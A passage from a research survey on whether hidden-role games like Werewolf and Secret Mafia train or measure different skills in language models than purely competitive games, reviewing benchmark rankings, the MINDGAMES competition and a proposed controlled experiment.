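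An earlier draft, *Social Gym and SPARTAN*, reports a larger reversal. Among seven models, Qwen3-32B ranked first at Chicken, with a rating of 1328, and last at Werewolf, with 817. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, the other scores more, and if neither does, both do badly. The rating depends only on which player scored more, so a driver who always goes straight can never score less than the other. The same is true of a player who always betrays the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model could therefore top such a ranking by following one fixed rule, without predicting what its opponent will do.

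The other half of the reversal looks fragile. When Qwen3-32B played as a villager in the ten-model tournament, it voted for a werewolf 63% of the time, compared with 40% expected by chance. That rate ranked fifth among the ten models.

Some low ranks may reflect a model's goals rather than its ability. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants smuggle goods past a sheriff and can offer a bribe. The player with the most gold wins. Accepting a bribe gives the sheriff more gold than an inspection does, but it lets the smuggler gain even more. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bags that came with a bribe. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, inspected 84% of them and ranked first.

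Hidden-role games also measure more than one skill. In more than half of the model-game pairings, the model's ratings for the two sides differed by over 100 points. GPT-5-mini was the best Resistance player (rated 1296) but an average spy (1076). Qwen3-1.7B ranked first at Insider partly because it asked such poor questions that the group rarely made progress, so the insider had to name the word and gave itself away. The other players then copied one accusation and caught the insider in 76% of the games where someone found the word, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini.

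Hidden-role ratings correlate with separate tests of theory of mind at 0.90 and 0.87. They correlate almost as closely with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, at 0.81 and 0.76, so the link to theory of mind may reflect overall ability more than a specific skill at inferring what others think.

The *MINDGAMES* (2026) competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference also included both kinds of game, with 944 agents from 76 teams. In Colonel Blotto, which is purely competitive, two players secretly divide troops among several battlefields, without talking, and try to predict each other over repeated rounds. The other games were a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with discussion, the word game Codenames for two teams of two, and the hidden-role game Secret Mafia for six players.

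Secret Mafia had its own track and the other three games shared one, so the competition did not produce a single ranking across all four. The Secret Mafia ranking was also the least reliable, because some agents often made invalid moves and others could rise by surviving these errors instead of playing well. Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma gave clearer results.

*Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes the agent that won the open division of the Secret Mafia track. The agent keeps notes on every player and a graph of who has accused, defended or voted for whom. If two players defend each other over several rounds, for example, that suggests a hidden partnership. The agent also chooses a tone, such as aggressive or confused, before it speaks. None of this would help in Colonel Blotto, where players don't accuse or defend each other. The design shows what its makers thought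 Mafia requires, but they did not test the parts by removing them one at a time in the competition. On 13 test cases with GPT-5-mini, the final version identified roles with 89% accuracy, compared with 62% for the first version, but it was hardly better than the first on two other models.

### Has anyone made a fair comparison?

None of these studies trained one copy of a model on hidden-role games and another on purely competitive games under the same conditions, then tested both copies on both kinds of game. The closest hidden-role study, by He and colleagues, did not train a comparison model on competitive games. *MARSHAL* has matched copies of a model, but none of its games have hidden roles.

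Combining results from separate studies cannot fill the gap. *SPIRAL* and the hidden-role experiment both used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but *SPIRAL* began with a base model that had much more to learn about answering questions. The hidden-role model had already learned to follow instructions and then to imitate stronger players. The amount of training looks similar, with about 51,000 samples in *SPIRAL* and 52,000 games in the hidden-role experiment, but a six-player game of Werewolf contains far more text than a hand of Kuhn Poker.

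The experiments also differed in how the models reasoned in writing. In *SPIRAL*, the models wrote well over a thousand characters of reasoning before each move. When an unstable version of the training made this reasoning disappear, their average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The hidden-role experiment used a version of Qwen3 that does not produce a separate chain of reasoning. If only one approach improves mathematics, the cause may be practice at written reasoning rather than the kind of game.

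A fairer test would keep one game and change only what players know about each other. Werewolf is unsuitable because the villagers would win at once if everyone could see the roles. Rescue the General and Hidden Agenda would work better, since moving, shooting and collecting fuel still matter when all sides are visible. Researchers could train one copy of a model with visible roles and another with hidden roles, for the same number of steps and against equally strong opponents. They could then test both copies with unfamiliar partners and ask each copy who is on which side and what the other players believe.
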